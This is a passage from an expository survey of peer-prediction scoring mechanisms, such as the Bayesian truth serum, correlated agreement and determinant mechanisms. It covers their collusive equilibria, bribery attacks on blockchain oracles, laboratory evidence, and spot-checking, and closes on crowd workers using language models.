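The robust version shows that a designer who only wants honest answers does not need logarithms. Logarithms are hard to avoid if the score should also show who knew most about the actual state.

The argument is simplest for a single forecaster. Suppose there are at least three possible outcomes, and her payment F depends only on the probability she gave to the one that occurred. The quadratic rule from the first section doesn't meet this condition, because it also takes account of how she divided the remaining probability. If she believes p(i) and states q(i), she chooses her statements to maximise

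Σ p(i) · F(q(i)),

subject to the stated probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum, p(i) · F′(q(i)) must equal the same number λ for every outcome. Honesty requires the maximum to be at q = p, so F′(p) = λ / p. Only λ log p, plus a constant, has that derivative.

Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities*, extend this to surveys with infinitely many respondents and a designer who doesn't know the prior. They let a respondent's payment in the honest equilibrium depend on the probabilities that she and the others give to the actual state and on how common each signal is, but not on the probabilities given to states that did not occur. If two respondents give the actual state similar probabilities, the difference between their payments must then be approximately proportional to the difference between the logarithms of those probabilities.

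To make the relation exact, they assume that payments vary smoothly and, roughly, that a third person's belief does not affect how the payment gap between two others responds to those two people's beliefs. Without the second assumption, other formulas also work, and Cvitanić and colleagues construct one by adding fourth-degree terms to a large multiple of the logarithm. A designer therefore has to use the logarithm only if they accept both assumptions, which are more mathematically convenient than obviously necessary.

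A second theorem drops the extra condition. If payments depend on beliefs only through the probabilities respondents gave to the actual state, any method that makes honesty a strict equilibrium must pay more to respondents who gave that state a higher probability. If a respondent who gave it a higher probability earned less in that state than one who gave it a lower probability, one of the two would gain by imitating the other.

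Under BTS, a respondent's total score in a large group of honest respondents is the logarithm of the probability she gives to the actual state, minus the group's average of that logarithm. At a good restaurant, visitors who enjoyed their meal gave "good" a probability of 0.914, and disappointed visitors gave it 0.533. Their total scores are 0.108 and −0.431, and the difference of 0.539 equals log(0.914 / 0.533). Prelec derives the same difference by comparing each answer's actual share with its prior share, so the guide rewards answers relative to the prior without learning the prior.

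Other payments could in principle satisfy the first condition, but respondents might have to list every possible distribution of answers and give each a probability. BTS asks only for an answer and a predicted percentage for each option. Kong and Schoenebeck tried replacing the logarithm in the information score with other functions from a broad class. With these functions, the average score still falls when reports carry less information, but honesty may no longer be an equilibrium.

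Cvitanić and colleagues prove that with finitely many respondents, no payment of this type can both balance its budget and make honesty an equilibrium under every prior. The scores also rank people by how well they anticipated the distribution of opinion, and this ranking was later used to choose an answer from a divided crowd. In an election survey or a product test, the organizer wants to know that distribution. But an economist who correctly judges how many of her colleagues expect high inflation may still be poor at forecasting inflation.

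## Other strategies these scores reward

The proofs so far assume that a visitor's peers are honest. If they aren't, the same score can reward strategies other than honesty, and a guide who sees only reports may never find out. Visitors might settle on reports that have nothing to do with their meals, or they might all swap the two answers. A bloc or an outsider with money might also make lying the best choice for everyone else. A designer can check a score for each of these problems before using it.

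### Ignoring the meal

In an uninformative equilibrium, nobody's report depends on her signal. Waggoner and Chen identify these equilibria using a simpler game with the same payments but no signals, in which each visitor just picks a report. The equilibria of this game are exactly the uninformative equilibria of the original. A game with finitely many choices always has an equilibrium, though the players may have to randomise. Every method with a finite list of possible reports therefore has an uninformative equilibrium, whatever its payment rule.

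In the restaurant example, the 2005 method with the quadratic rule also rewards several strategies other than honesty. If everyone always says "high", each visitor earns 0.882, and a lone visitor who says "low" earns only 0.624. If everyone always says "low", each earns 0.358, and a lone visitor who says "high" loses 0.147. In both cases, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. Visitors who always say "high" also earn almost 50% more than honest visitors, who average 0.595.

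Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, work out every equilibrium of the 2005 method for two answers. They assume that having a signal makes a visitor think it more common among her peers, as it does here. Under this assumption the method always has between seven and nine equilibria, and in each one all the visitors use the same strategy. Their formulas give seven for the restaurant.

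| Chance of saying "high" after a high experience | Chance of saying "high" after a low experience | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.882 |
| 100% | 22% | 0.641 |
| 100% | 0% (honesty) | 0.595 |
| 55% | 100% | 0.561 |
| 66% | 66% | 0.534 |
| 87% | 0% | 0.521 |
| 0% | 0% | 0.358 |

The 22% in the second row is a tipping point. If more than 22% of disappointed visitors lie, the others expect a peer to say "high" with a probability above the quadratic rule's threshold of 0.662, so they can expect a higher score if they lie too. If fewer than 22% lie, the liars can expect a higher score if they go back to telling the truth.

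The same arithmetic gives the size a bloc needs to change what other visitors should say. Suppose the owner's friends always say "high", the guide pairs visitors at random, and everyone knows roughly how many friends there are. Once the friends make up 22% of visitors, a disappointed stranger does better by saying "high". A rival who wants bad reviews needs fewer people. If 13% of visitors always say "low", a stranger who enjoyed her meal thinks her peer will say "high" with probability below 0.662, so she does better by saying "low". The bloc doesn't have to recruit, pay or talk to anyone else, because the guide's payments reward strangers for giving the same report as the bloc.

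Random pairing stops members of a bloc from choosing each other as peers. Waggoner and Chen point out that the ESP Game paired its players at random for this reason, so the image was the only thing they could coordinate on. Random pairing helps less when one answer is an obvious choice for everybody, such as "high" when rating a popular restaurant.

### What the Bayesian truth serum pays a dishonest group

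Under BTS, visitors get no points just for agreeing. If all the visitors say "high" and predict that 100% will, the actual share equals the predicted share, so the information score is log 1 = 0. The prediction score is also zero. Visitors also score zero if they ignore their meals, say "high" at random 70% of the time and predict that 70% will say "high".

The formula gives no finite score to a lone dissenter in the unanimous group, because her answer has a predicted share of zero. If the form caps predictions at 99%, her answer has a predicted share of 1%. In a group of 1,000, its actual share is 0.1%, so her information score is −2.3 and she should have gone along with the others. In a group of 50, its actual share is 2%, and she earns about 0.69. Unanimity is therefore less stable in small groups, although small groups also weaken the case for honesty under BTS.

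Swapping the answers is a more serious problem. Suppose every visitor says "low" after a high experience and "high" after a low one, and adjusts her prediction to match. The guide then receives all the visitors' information but publishes the opposite of what they think. The BTS formula treats the two words alike, so each visitor gets exactly the score she would have earned in an honest group. The proof that honesty is an equilibrium therefore also shows that swapping is one, called a relabelling equilibrium.

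Prelec proved that no equilibrium has a higher average information score than honesty. Kong and Schoenebeck give a short proof. In any equilibrium the visitors predict one another's reports as well as they can, so the average information score is the mutual information between a visitor's report and the distribution of all the reports, given a peer's signal. A visitor who ignores her signal, or sometimes misreports it, can only reduce that information. Swapping the reports leaves it unchanged, so another equilibrium can tie with honesty. The theorem requires an infinitely large group.

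The theorem covers the information score, but visitors care about their total score. When the two scores have equal weight, the totals always average zero, so a unanimous group earns as much as an honest one. Kong and Schoenebeck show that if the information score gets more weight, honesty has the highest total of any equilibrium, though still tied with swapping. When the information score counts double in the restaurant example, honest visitors average 0.071 and unanimous ones average zero. But the guide then has to fund the payments, and in a finite group the unequal weights also break the exact cancellation that made an honest prediction best.

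Under BTS, visitors' own predictions change with what the group does, so there is nothing to gain from a report that everybody expected. The 2005 method can't adjust in this way because its forecasts assume honest reports. The guide still treats a report of "high" as a forecast of 0.757 even when everyone always says "high". Kong and Schoenebeck find that it isn't enough to subtract the score that the prior forecast of 0.70 would have earned and pay visitors only for improving on it. In the restaurant example, this change makes matters worse. Honest visitors then average 0.015, while a group that always says "high" earns 0.062 and one that always says "low" earns 0.338.

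### Why honesty ties with swapping

Under the 2005 method, swapping is not an equilibrium in the restaurant example. If all the others swap, a disappointed visitor expects her peer to say "high" with probability 0.433. That is below 0.662, so she should say "low", which is the truth. A group that did swap would average a score of only 0.386. This protection depends on the guide's prior, under which "high" is the more common experience.

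A scoring formula that doesn't use the prior cannot guarantee that honesty earns more than swapping. Imagine a second town where the two experiences trade places, so that every probability of "high" in the example becomes a probability of "low". Honest visitors in the first town and swapping visitors in the second produce reports with the same distribution, so the formula must give both groups the same average payment. Likewise, swapping visitors in the first town earn the same as honest visitors in the second. If honesty earned strictly more than swapping in both towns, honest visitors in the first would earn both more and less than honest visitors in the second. That is impossible, so in at least one town swapping earns at least as much as honesty.

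Kong and colleagues give the basic reason, which is that respondents can always permute their signals, and Kong and Schoenebeck extend it to a proof for any number of answers. Knowing the prior doesn't help either if the prior is symmetric between the two signals. When "high" and "low" are equally likely beforehand, the second town is the same as the first, so the guide can't tell them apart.

Kong and Schoenebeck think relabelling is unlikely in practice because it is unnatural and risky, and takes as much effort as honesty. That seems right for strangers reviewing a restaurant, who would have to agree on the code beforehand, and anyone who didn't know it would lose money. The argument is weaker for respondents who can coordinate easily or who learn from the payments alone, since the payments give them no reason to prefer truthful answers to relabelled ones. If the guide could check a few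 of the answers, it could tell which code the group was using.

### Ranking the guarantees

Papers on these methods often call a score "truthful", which usually means only that honesty is an equilibrium. Kong and Schoenebeck distinguish several stronger properties, and the table lists the main ones from weakest to strongest.

| Guarantee | Where it holds |
|---|---|
| Honesty is an equilibrium | The 2005 method with the right prior; BTS in a large group |
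| No equilibrium pays more than honesty | BTS in an infinitely large group |
| Honesty pays strictly more than every equilibrium except relabelling | The most a designer can guarantee without knowing the prior |
| Honesty pays strictly more than every other equilibrium | A modified 2005 method, with a known prior that favours one signal |

A mechanism can meet the second guarantee without achieving much. BTS with equal weights, for example, meets it by paying every group an average of zero. The third guarantee is more useful. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves an approximate version of it. When everyone uses the same strategy, any equilibrium that pays nearly as much as honesty must be close to a relabelling.

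Kong and colleagues reach the fourth by changing the 2005 method in two steps. They first choose a scoring rule that pays more for honesty than for any other equilibrium in which reports carry some information. For the restaurant, their formula pays 0.495 when both visitors say "high", 1 when both say "low", and nothing when they differ. Honest visitors average 0.392, compared with 0.382 in the best mixed equilibrium.

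A group that always says "low" would still earn 1, so the guide also charges a visitor whenever all the *other* visitors give the same report. She can't affect that charge, so her incentives and the set of equilibria don't change. But honest visitors sometimes agree by chance, and the charge must not wipe out their lead of 0.011. By Kong and colleagues' condition, the guide needs at least 19 visitors. With 19 visitors and a charge of about 0.68, those who all say "low" earn 0.32 each, while honest visitors earn 0.383.

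Honesty's lead is small, and it holds only over other equilibria. A group that could enforce an agreement among its members would swap the answers under this rule, because most visitors would then say "low" and collect the larger payment. Before the charge, swapping pays 0.594, 50% more than honesty. It isn't an equilibrium, because each disappointed member would earn more by breaking the agreement. Kong and Schoenebeck therefore define a stronger property, under which honesty pays each respondent at least as much as any set of strategies, whether or not those strategies form an equilibrium. Some methods that score many questions at once have this property.

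It also matters when visitors coordinate. According to Kong and colleagues, Jurca and Faltings designed payments that usually leave honesty as the only equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy without randomising. These payments protect against visitors who make their plan before they eat. If visitors can discuss the meal afterwards and then decide what to report, several equilibria always remain, even if they don't pay one another.

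### What players did in the laboratory

Miller and colleagues argued that people would probably choose the honest equilibrium because they can't easily communicate and would rather not lie. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues tested this on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They used the method of Jurca and Faltings, which includes the 2005 method as a special case.

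Players imagined they were children at Halloween. Each group visited a house that was equally likely to be type A, where 20% of the sweets were M&M's and the rest were gummy bears, or type B, where 70% were M&M's. Each child secretly received one sweet and told a clown which kind it was, and the clown paid according to a table everyone could see. The instructions said players could claim either kind. A game lasted 20 or 30 rounds, and after each round players saw a summary of what the others had claimed. They earned $1 plus their average payment per round, which could be anything from $0.10 to $1.50. Almost 2,000 people took part in the main experiment.

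| Payment rule | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all make the same claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, larger payment for matching on M&M's | $0.91 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | About 46% of games ended with everyone claiming M&M's |
| Three players, equal payment for any match | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% of games settled on gummy bears |
| Four players, unanimity not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | No game settled on honesty |
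| Four players, unanimity an equilibrium but badly paid | $0.50 | $0.15 | No game settled on honesty |
| One player, fixed payment | $0.90 | $0.90 | Two thirds of players were honest in every round |

Under the two three-player rules, at most about 5% of games ended with everyone honest. The tipping-point calculation from the restaurant helps explain the first result. With those payments, a player holding a gummy bear should claim M&M's if more than about 21% of the others always do so. In the experiment, a third of the players claimed M&M's throughout, and another third switched to claiming it along the way.

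When every match paid the same, no answer offered players a higher payment. But gummy bears were slightly more common, at 55%, and players used that to coordinate, as some explained in the survey afterwards. At the start, 32% of players were honest, compared with 16% under the first rule, so equal payments delayed the collapse of honest reporting but didn't prevent it.

The four-player rules compared each player with all the others, which let the experimenters remove the unanimous equilibria or make them pay badly. Players mostly avoided those equilibria but didn't become honest. When unanimity was not an equilibrium, more than half the players chose almost at random, perhaps because they couldn't understand the table. In the last of the peer-prediction games, 26% ended up always claiming M&M's, even though the whole group would have earned very little by doing so. Some 16% to 20% of players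 were honest throughout under these rules, so making honesty the best-paid equilibrium wasn't enough to get most players to adopt it.

The fixed payment produced the most honesty, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. Players who received it played alone and never saw anyone else's claims, so they couldn't coordinate. Honesty also took no effort, since they only had to name a sweet they had been given. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when honesty is as easy as scheming, and may suit tasks where finding out the truth takes much more work. The experiment didn't test such a task. Kong and colleagues add that players learned only what each combination of claims would pay, whereas a real survey organiser could tell respondents that honesty is an equilibrium. Repeated rounds with feedback also make coordination much easier than a single survey does.

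### Paying voters to agree on a blockchain

Some blockchain systems settle questions with money at stake by paying people for answers that agree. A blockchain can run programs that hold and transfer money, but these programs can't look up facts about the outside world, such as the dollar price of a currency. They need an oracle, a service that supplies those facts. *SchellingCoin* (Buterin, 2014) proposed an oracle for the Ethereum blockchain that relies on no single trusted source. It is named after the Schelling point, an answer that people choose without communicating because they expect others to choose it too. The hope is that this answer will be the truth.

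In the protocol that Kauri's *On Oracles and Schelling Points* describes, users first submit a hash of the price, a scrambled code that commits them to a number without revealing it. They submit the number itself in the next block. Nobody can copy an answer during the first step. But the protocol still pays by output agreement, so any answer that people expect to win is an equilibrium.

In *The P + epsilon Attack*, Buterin (2015) describes a bribe that exploits this and credits the idea to Andrew Miller. Voters decide whether a statement is true, and everyone who votes with the majority earns P. Suppose P is $10 and the statement is false. An attacker promises that if the majority votes "false", anyone who voted "true" will get $11 from the attacker, slightly more than P. If the majority votes "true", the attacker pays nothing.

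| Majority vote | Pay for voting "false" | Pay for voting "true" without the bribe | Pay for voting "true" with the bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| "False" | $10 | $0 | $11 |
| "True" | $0 | $10 | $10 |

With the bribe, voting "true" pays more whatever the others do. Even a voter who is certain that the attack will fail should join it, because the attacker bears the cost of failure. If everyone reasons this way, the majority votes "true" and the attacker gets a false answer without paying anything.

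The 2005 method has the same weakness. A visitor who says "high" instead of "low" loses at most 0.504 points, or $23.20 at $46 a point, and she loses that much only when her peer says "low". If the pairings are public, the restaurant's owner can promise $24 to anyone who says "high" when her peer says "low". Every visitor should then say "high", so the owner never has to pay.

The attack works only if voters believe the briber's promise, which a blockchain program can make credible by holding the money and paying it out automatically. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) implements such programs for bribing Ethereum's validators, the participants who confirm its transactions. One program pays validators to leave, which can slow or stop the network. The paper estimates the best bribe at 9.23 ether per validator, about $34,000 at the time. Validators do a different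 job from oracle voters, but the programs show that this kind of commitment is practical.

Kauri describes a reason for would-be attackers to distrust one another. If honest voters share a fixed reward, each earns more when others vote wrongly, so a voter can gain by promising to join an attack and then telling the truth. This may break up a cartel based on promises, but it does little against Miller's bribe, which pays for recorded votes.

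One defence Buterin considers is to let a later vote decide whom to reward for an earlier one, so that an attacker would have to corrupt every future round. But if the attacker actually pays the bribe in one later round, voters in all the rounds before it have a reason to cooperate with the attacker. Another defence is for voters to agree to split their votes, so that they collect some of the bribe while the truth still wins narrowly. But each voter would then do better by always voting for the attacker's answer, so the agreement would not hold.

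Large deposits work better. Voters in the minority lose part of their deposit, or all of it when the vote is nearly even. The bribe then has to exceed the deposit instead of the reward for a single vote. The attack can still cost nothing if it succeeds, but the attacker must convince voters that it has enough money to pay them if the attack fails. Buterin also concedes that enough voters may be honest, and points out that Bitcoin-style mining is open to the same bribe in theory but has survived.

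UMA, an oracle that also relies on voters, pays them in its own token. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* explains that the token should lose value if people discover that somebody has corrupted the oracle, which gives voters a reason to refuse bribes. This protection works only if outsiders can recognise a false answer. If the dispute is over what the question meant, they may never agree that the vote was wrong, and the token may keep its value. A voter with a large bet on the outcome may also win more from a false answer than she could lose on her tokens.

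## Repairs by scoring many questions and checking a few answers

The methods so far required the guide either to know that 70% of experiences are high or to ask visitors for forecasts. If the guide asks visitors about many restaurants, it can instead count how often each says "high". It can then work out how often two visitors would agree by chance and pay them only for agreeing more often than that.

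Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, turned this idea into a payment rule for questions with two answers. Suppose Ann and Bob have both reviewed one restaurant, and each has reviewed ten more that the other hasn't visited. Ann rated six of her ten "high", and Bob rated eight of his "high". Two people answering at random with those frequencies would agree with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. If Ann and Bob agree about the shared restaurant, each earns 1 − 0.56 = 0.44. If they disagree, each loses 0.56.

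Suppose each restaurant in town is good with probability 0.8, as in the original example. Two honest visitors to the same restaurant both have a high experience with probability 0.53 and both a low one with probability 0.13, so they agree with probability 0.66. Their reports about different restaurants match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Honest visitors therefore earn 0.66 − 0.58 = 0.08 on average. If both always say "high", they agree about everything and earn 1 − 1 = 0. If they toss coins to choose their reports, they also earn 0 on average, even if the coins are weighted to give "high" 70% of the time.

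Each report counts once towards agreement, which is added to the score, and once towards chance agreement, which is subtracted. After a bad meal, a visitor who says "low" gains 0.433 in expected agreement and loses 0.30 for chance agreement, for a net 0.133. If she says "high", she nets 0.567 − 0.70 = −0.133. She should say "high" only when she thinks her peer is more likely than usual to say it, and the usual rate depends on the town. If 95% of restaurants were good, honest visitors would say "high" 77.5% of the time. A disappointed visitor would expect her peer to say "high" with probability 0.722, which is below the usual rate, so she should still say "low".

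Honesty also pays at least as much as any other equilibrium. Every way of reporting is a mixture of four pure strategies: telling the truth, swapping the answers, always saying "high" and always saying "low". Average pay is linear in each visitor's mixture, so no mixture can beat the best pair of pure strategies. Two honest visitors earn 0.08 each, and so do two who swap. An honest visitor paired with a swapper loses 0.08, and any pair that includes a constant answerer earns nothing.

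Because guessing earns nothing, the rule also rewards effort. In Dasgupta and Ghosh's model, each question has a true answer, and a worker who raises her accuracy from 60% to 80% triples her expected pay. If visiting a restaurant takes $1 worth of effort, a point must be worth at least $12.50 to make the visit worthwhile. As under the 2005 method, this minimum rises when the answer is easier to predict without a visit. It is about $200 if 99% of restaurants are good.

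### Questions with more than two answers

When a question has more than two possible answers, paying for exact agreement can reward people for merging neighbouring answers. Suppose essay graders choose between "poor", "fair" and "good", which they use 30%, 30% and 40% of the time. Two graders of the same essay both answer "poor" with probability 0.16. If they graded different essays, that probability would be 0.09, so the difference is +0.07. The table gives this difference for every pair of grades.

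| First grader | Second grader: "poor" | "Fair" | "Good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Poor" | +0.07 | +0.02 | −0.09 |
| "Fair" | +0.02 | +0.03 | −0.05 |
| "Good" | −0.09 | −0.05 | +0.14 |

Under the rule for exact agreement, honest graders earn 0.24, the sum of the diagonal. If they all write "fair" on the poor essays too, they gain the two entries of 0.02 and earn 0.28.

The correlated agreement mechanism removes this temptation. In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) proposed counting two grades as agreeing whenever their entry in the table is positive, even if the grades differ. Honest graders collect every positive entry and no negative one, for a total of 0.28 here. Any other strategy can only lose a positive entry or pick up a negative one. Each row and column adds up to zero, so a grader who gives every essay the same grade earns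 nothing. The designer needs to know only the signs of the table's entries, and the method works with as few as two people and three questions.

To see how often students could gain by merging grades in practice, Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students gave one another on 104 questions in 17 online courses. Rewarding exact agreement is safe when one student's grade makes every different grade from another student less likely. This was true of about a third of the questions with three possible grades and of none with more.

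The mechanism can't distinguish between grades whose rows have the same signs. In the essay example, these are "poor" and "fair", so graders who merge the two earn exactly as much as honest graders. About half of the 104 questions didn't have this problem. A five-point scale on which each grade is positively correlated with its neighbours also avoids it, because every row then has a different pattern of signs. Shnayder and colleagues prove that no scoring table based on the signs alone can do better, and that for some patterns of grades even knowing the exact numbers wouldn't help.

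A designer who doesn't know the signs can estimate them from the reports on one half of the questions and use them to score the other half. Graders have little to gain from manipulating the estimate, because even if they could choose the signs themselves, no combination of signs and strategy would earn them more than honesty under the correct signs. Estimation errors allow small gains, which shrink as the number of questions grows. People also differ in how they grade. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users* (Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues, 2020) handles this by sorting them into groups, with an approximate version of the same guarantee.

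### Pricing each answer by its frequency

Having many questions also helps the peer truth serum, which pays 1 divided by an answer's frequency for a match. The guide can measure the frequencies in the reports, so it doesn't have to know them in advance.

Measured frequencies are also safer than fixed ones. If the guide assumed that 30% of reports would be "low" and never updated the figure, visitors who all said "low" would collect $3.33 every time. If it measures the frequency instead, a match pays them only $1, because every report is "low", while honest visitors average $1.19.

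According to *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, honesty is an equilibrium under the serum if a visitor thinks her peer is more likely to have a given signal when she has it herself than when she has any other signal. The essay graders meet this condition, and the serum can distinguish "poor" from "fair", which correlated agreement couldn't do. Honest graders average 1.68, compared with 1.58 for graders who merge the two grades. But the guide needs enough reports to measure the frequencies well.

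### A guarantee from four restaurants

With two possible answers, four questions are enough for the determinant mechanism, which Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, designed to work without any prior knowledge. The guide divides the restaurants that Ann and Bob have both reviewed into two groups. For each group it makes a two-by-two table of their reports and computes

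(both "high") × (both "low") − (only Ann "high") × (only Bob "high").

This number is the table's determinant, and the payment is the product of the two groups' determinants. If Ann always says "high", both determinants are zero. If her tastes are the reverse of Bob's, both tend to be negative, and their product is still positive. In Kong's example with eleven questions, determinants of −6 and −4 give a payment of 24.

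The expected determinant is proportional to the same expression with probabilities in place of counts, which for honest visitors is 0.53 × 0.13 − 0.17² = 0.04. Misreporting multiplies it by a number between −1 and 1. If Ann reports half of her low experiences as "high", that number is 0.5, so each determinant halves on average and her expected payment falls to a quarter. Only honesty and swapping avoid a reduction. No other strategy pays Ann more on average than honesty, whatever Bob does, so honesty is a dominant strategy. She and Bob don't need to share a prior. The proof assumes that Ann treats all the restaurants alike, which the guide can encourage by presenting them in random order.

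With C possible answers, each group needs at least C questions, or its determinant is always zero. Honesty then earns the most on average, but a single payment can depend heavily on luck. With four restaurants, an honest visitor receives nothing about 96% of the time, gains a point 2.2% of the time and loses one 1.6% of the time. More questions make the payment more reliable. If three or more informative graders make independent errors, the differences between their expected scores are also proportional to the differences in their true grading quality. Kong (2022) found in *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* that the determinant may not be the best measure for rewarding effort, and built a wider family of payments that come close to the best.

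### Why a garbled report earns less

Kong and Schoenebeck explain most of these results with the same argument they use for BTS. Suppose the guide could pay Ann the mutual information between her reports and Bob's. Ann produces her reports by processing her signals, and processing can't add information about what Bob will say, so no strategy earns her more than honesty. The argument works for any measure of dependence that processing can't increase.

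The guide can't pay this amount directly, because it depends on probabilities and the guide sees only reports. It needs a payment that equals the measure on average. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule and correlated agreement both pay, on average, half the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the table of differences, which is one such measure. The determinant is another. The standard measure contains a logarithm, which can't be estimated without bias from any finite number of questions. The squared determinant contains only products of probabilities, so a few questions are enough to estimate it without bias.

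The table gives the average pay of honest and dishonest groups. The figures for the determinant mechanism are based on each pair having 20 restaurants in common.

| What all visitors do | Agreement beyond chance | Peer truth serum, measured frequencies | Determinant mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.08 | 1.19 | 12.96 |
| Report half of their low experiences as "high" | 0.02 | 1.08 | 0.81 |
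| Always say "high" | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Swap the answers | 0.08 | 1.19 | 12.96 |

When the payment is a measure of this kind, one person's lie also lowers the pay of everyone paired with her, because her reports now carry less information about theirs. A group therefore has a shared interest in honest members but not in correct labels, since swapping labels still pays the same as honesty in every column.

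### What more questions leave unsolved

Zheng and colleagues state the labelling problem as a general limit. Suppose the designer knows exactly how often each of Ann's answers occurs with each of Bob's, but not which label belongs to which of Ann's answers. If the designer can't work out the labels from other knowledge, no mechanism can make honesty a strict equilibrium. In the restaurant example, the designer can work them out by knowing that visitors tend to have similar experiences, as long as Bob is honest. If Bob has swapped his answers too, the same reasoning mislabels both sets of answers.

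Another limit applies when a designer wants to know how likely each state is, rather than what a respondent observed. Zheng and colleagues consider two respondents whose signals are independent given the state, and payments that score each question separately. In this setting, a designer who is uncertain about the underlying probabilities can't ask for a summary, such as an expected star rating, unless that summary reveals the respondent's whole belief.

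The guarantees also concern average pay, but many people care about something else. Suppose a visitor gets a bonus only if she wins the $3.33 payment that the peer truth serum makes for a match on "low". She wins it with probability 0.13 if she is honest and 0.30 if she says "low" whatever she ate. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* shows that common methods fail in this way unless signals meet strong conditions.

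Miller and colleagues suggested letting the score set the chance of winning a prize. This solves the problem, but a single lottery makes pay depend more on luck and less on the quality of the reports. Splitting the questions into batches and holding a lottery for each reduces this effect. The paper also proposes a method for two answers called enforced agreement, which fixes in advance how many times each answer may count. If the guide allows 70 "high" reports in 100 and Ann submits 80, it changes ten of them to "low" at random and then pays her for matching Bob, so she gains nothing by overusing the popular answer. In most of the paper's tests with two answers, this method responded more strongly to effort than the others that met the same standard, even when it required equal numbers of each answer.

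People may adjust their strategy to what they earn. If a share h of visitors are honest and the rest always say "high", honest visitors earn 0.08h on average and the rest earn nothing. Honest visitors therefore earn more however few they are, so there is no tipping point like that of the 2005 method. Shnayder and colleagues cite simulations of learning in which honesty was considerably more stable under mechanisms that reward it more than other strategies. But if swappers outnumber honest visitors, swappers earn more and swapping should spread. A tipping point also returns if honesty takes work. If a visit costs $1 and a point is worth $25, an honest visitor makes $2h − $1 on average, so visitors will stop going unless at least half of the others are honest.

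### Easy signals that everyone shares

All these methods assume that visitors have nothing to coordinate on except their meals. Suppose half the restaurants have a blue sign and half have a red one, and the colour has nothing to do with the food. If every visitor says "high" at a blue sign and "low" at a red one, two visitors always agree about the same restaurant and agree half the time about different ones. Each earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, more than six times what honest visitors earn, and doesn't need to eat there to do so. The peer truth serum pays them $2.00, compared with $1.19 for honest visitors, and the determinant mechanism pays them 39 times as much as honest visitors.

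The mutual-information argument doesn't prevent this, because the colour of the sign is a different signal from the meal, not a garbled version of it. Visitors' reports carry more information about one another when they are based on the colour. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) gives more realistic examples, such as an essay's length, formatting and grammatical errors, which students can see at a glance. A cheap signal is one like these, which is easy to observe and which respondents can report in place of one that takes effort to observe.

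Gao and colleagues prove that no scoring method can rule out the problem without knowledge of how the signals are distributed. Suppose a method can elicit either of two patterns of reports and pays more for the first. In some town, the restaurants' signs follow the first pattern and visitors' meals follow the second, so visitors earn more by reporting the signs. If the method pays the same for both patterns, visitors still do better by reporting the signs whenever a meal takes any effort.

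The theorem shows only that such towns can exist. Visitors also have to agree on the same low-effort signal, and strangers who answer once may fail to do so. But people can agree on an obvious signal without discussion, and players in the Halloween experiment coordinated on a cue as minor as which sweet was more common.

### Checking a few answers

A designer can break this coordination by checking some answers against those of a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant who regrades a few essays. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that blind agreement is no longer stable if there is any chance that a participant's peer is a trusted person who reports accurately, because honest answers earn more against such a peer than a constant answer, which earns nothing. The payments must still be large enough to cover the effort.

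But if the guide is going to check some answers anyway, it might not need peer scoring. Gao and colleagues compare peer-prediction scores with a flat fee as ways to pay people for unchecked answers.

Suppose a point is worth $50, a visit takes effort worth $1, and the guide sometimes sends an inspector whose experiences follow the same pattern as the visitors'. The guide scores checked reports by their agreement with the inspector beyond chance. On a checked restaurant, an honest visitor expects to earn 0.08 × $50 = $4, and a visitor who follows the signs expects to earn nothing. If the guide pays a flat fee for unchecked reports, checking a quarter of all reports is enough to cover the cost of a visit, and honesty is then a best strategy whatever other visitors do.

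If the guide instead scores unchecked reports against other visitors' reports, visitors who all follow the signs expect 0.5 × $50 = $25 for each unchecked report. Honest visitors expect $4 for every report, checked or not, or $3 after subtracting $1 for effort. The guide has to check more than 88% of reports before a group of honest visitors earns more than a group of sign-followers. It has to check about 90% to make a single visitor abandon a group of sign-followers. Peer scoring makes things worse because the checks have to outweigh the money visitors earn from peer scores by coordinating.

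Gao and colleagues show that under natural conditions, adding peer scores never reduces the number of checks needed for any method they examined. These methods include output agreement, the multi-question methods available in 2016 and the robust Bayesian truth serum. A grading system based on the flat-fee approach also worked well in a large university class over three years.

Dasgupta and Ghosh argue instead that random checks on the scale required would waste a great deal of effort. Part of the disagreement is about costs, because Gao and colleagues count only the checks and treat payments as free, which suits course marks better than wages. Gao and colleagues also require honesty to beat the best-paid low-effort equilibrium. If respondents never find a low-effort signal, peer scoring can motivate them without any checks.

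Checks can also support peer scores. Gao and colleagues describe a system by de Alfaro and others that arranges students in layers. Teaching assistants check the top layer, and the system scores each lower layer against the one above it. If the top layer has enough reason to be honest, the second does too, and so on down, so honesty is the only equilibrium. But the students have to know which layer they are in, and the system treats them differently.

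### Crowd workers who consult the same language model

Crowd workers can now use a language model to answer almost any question with little effort. Workers who paste a labelling task into the same model get similar answers, and if the task is multiple-choice, there is no writing style to reveal what they did. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts correlated agreement to this problem. In its version, the person who commissions the labels also queries a model.

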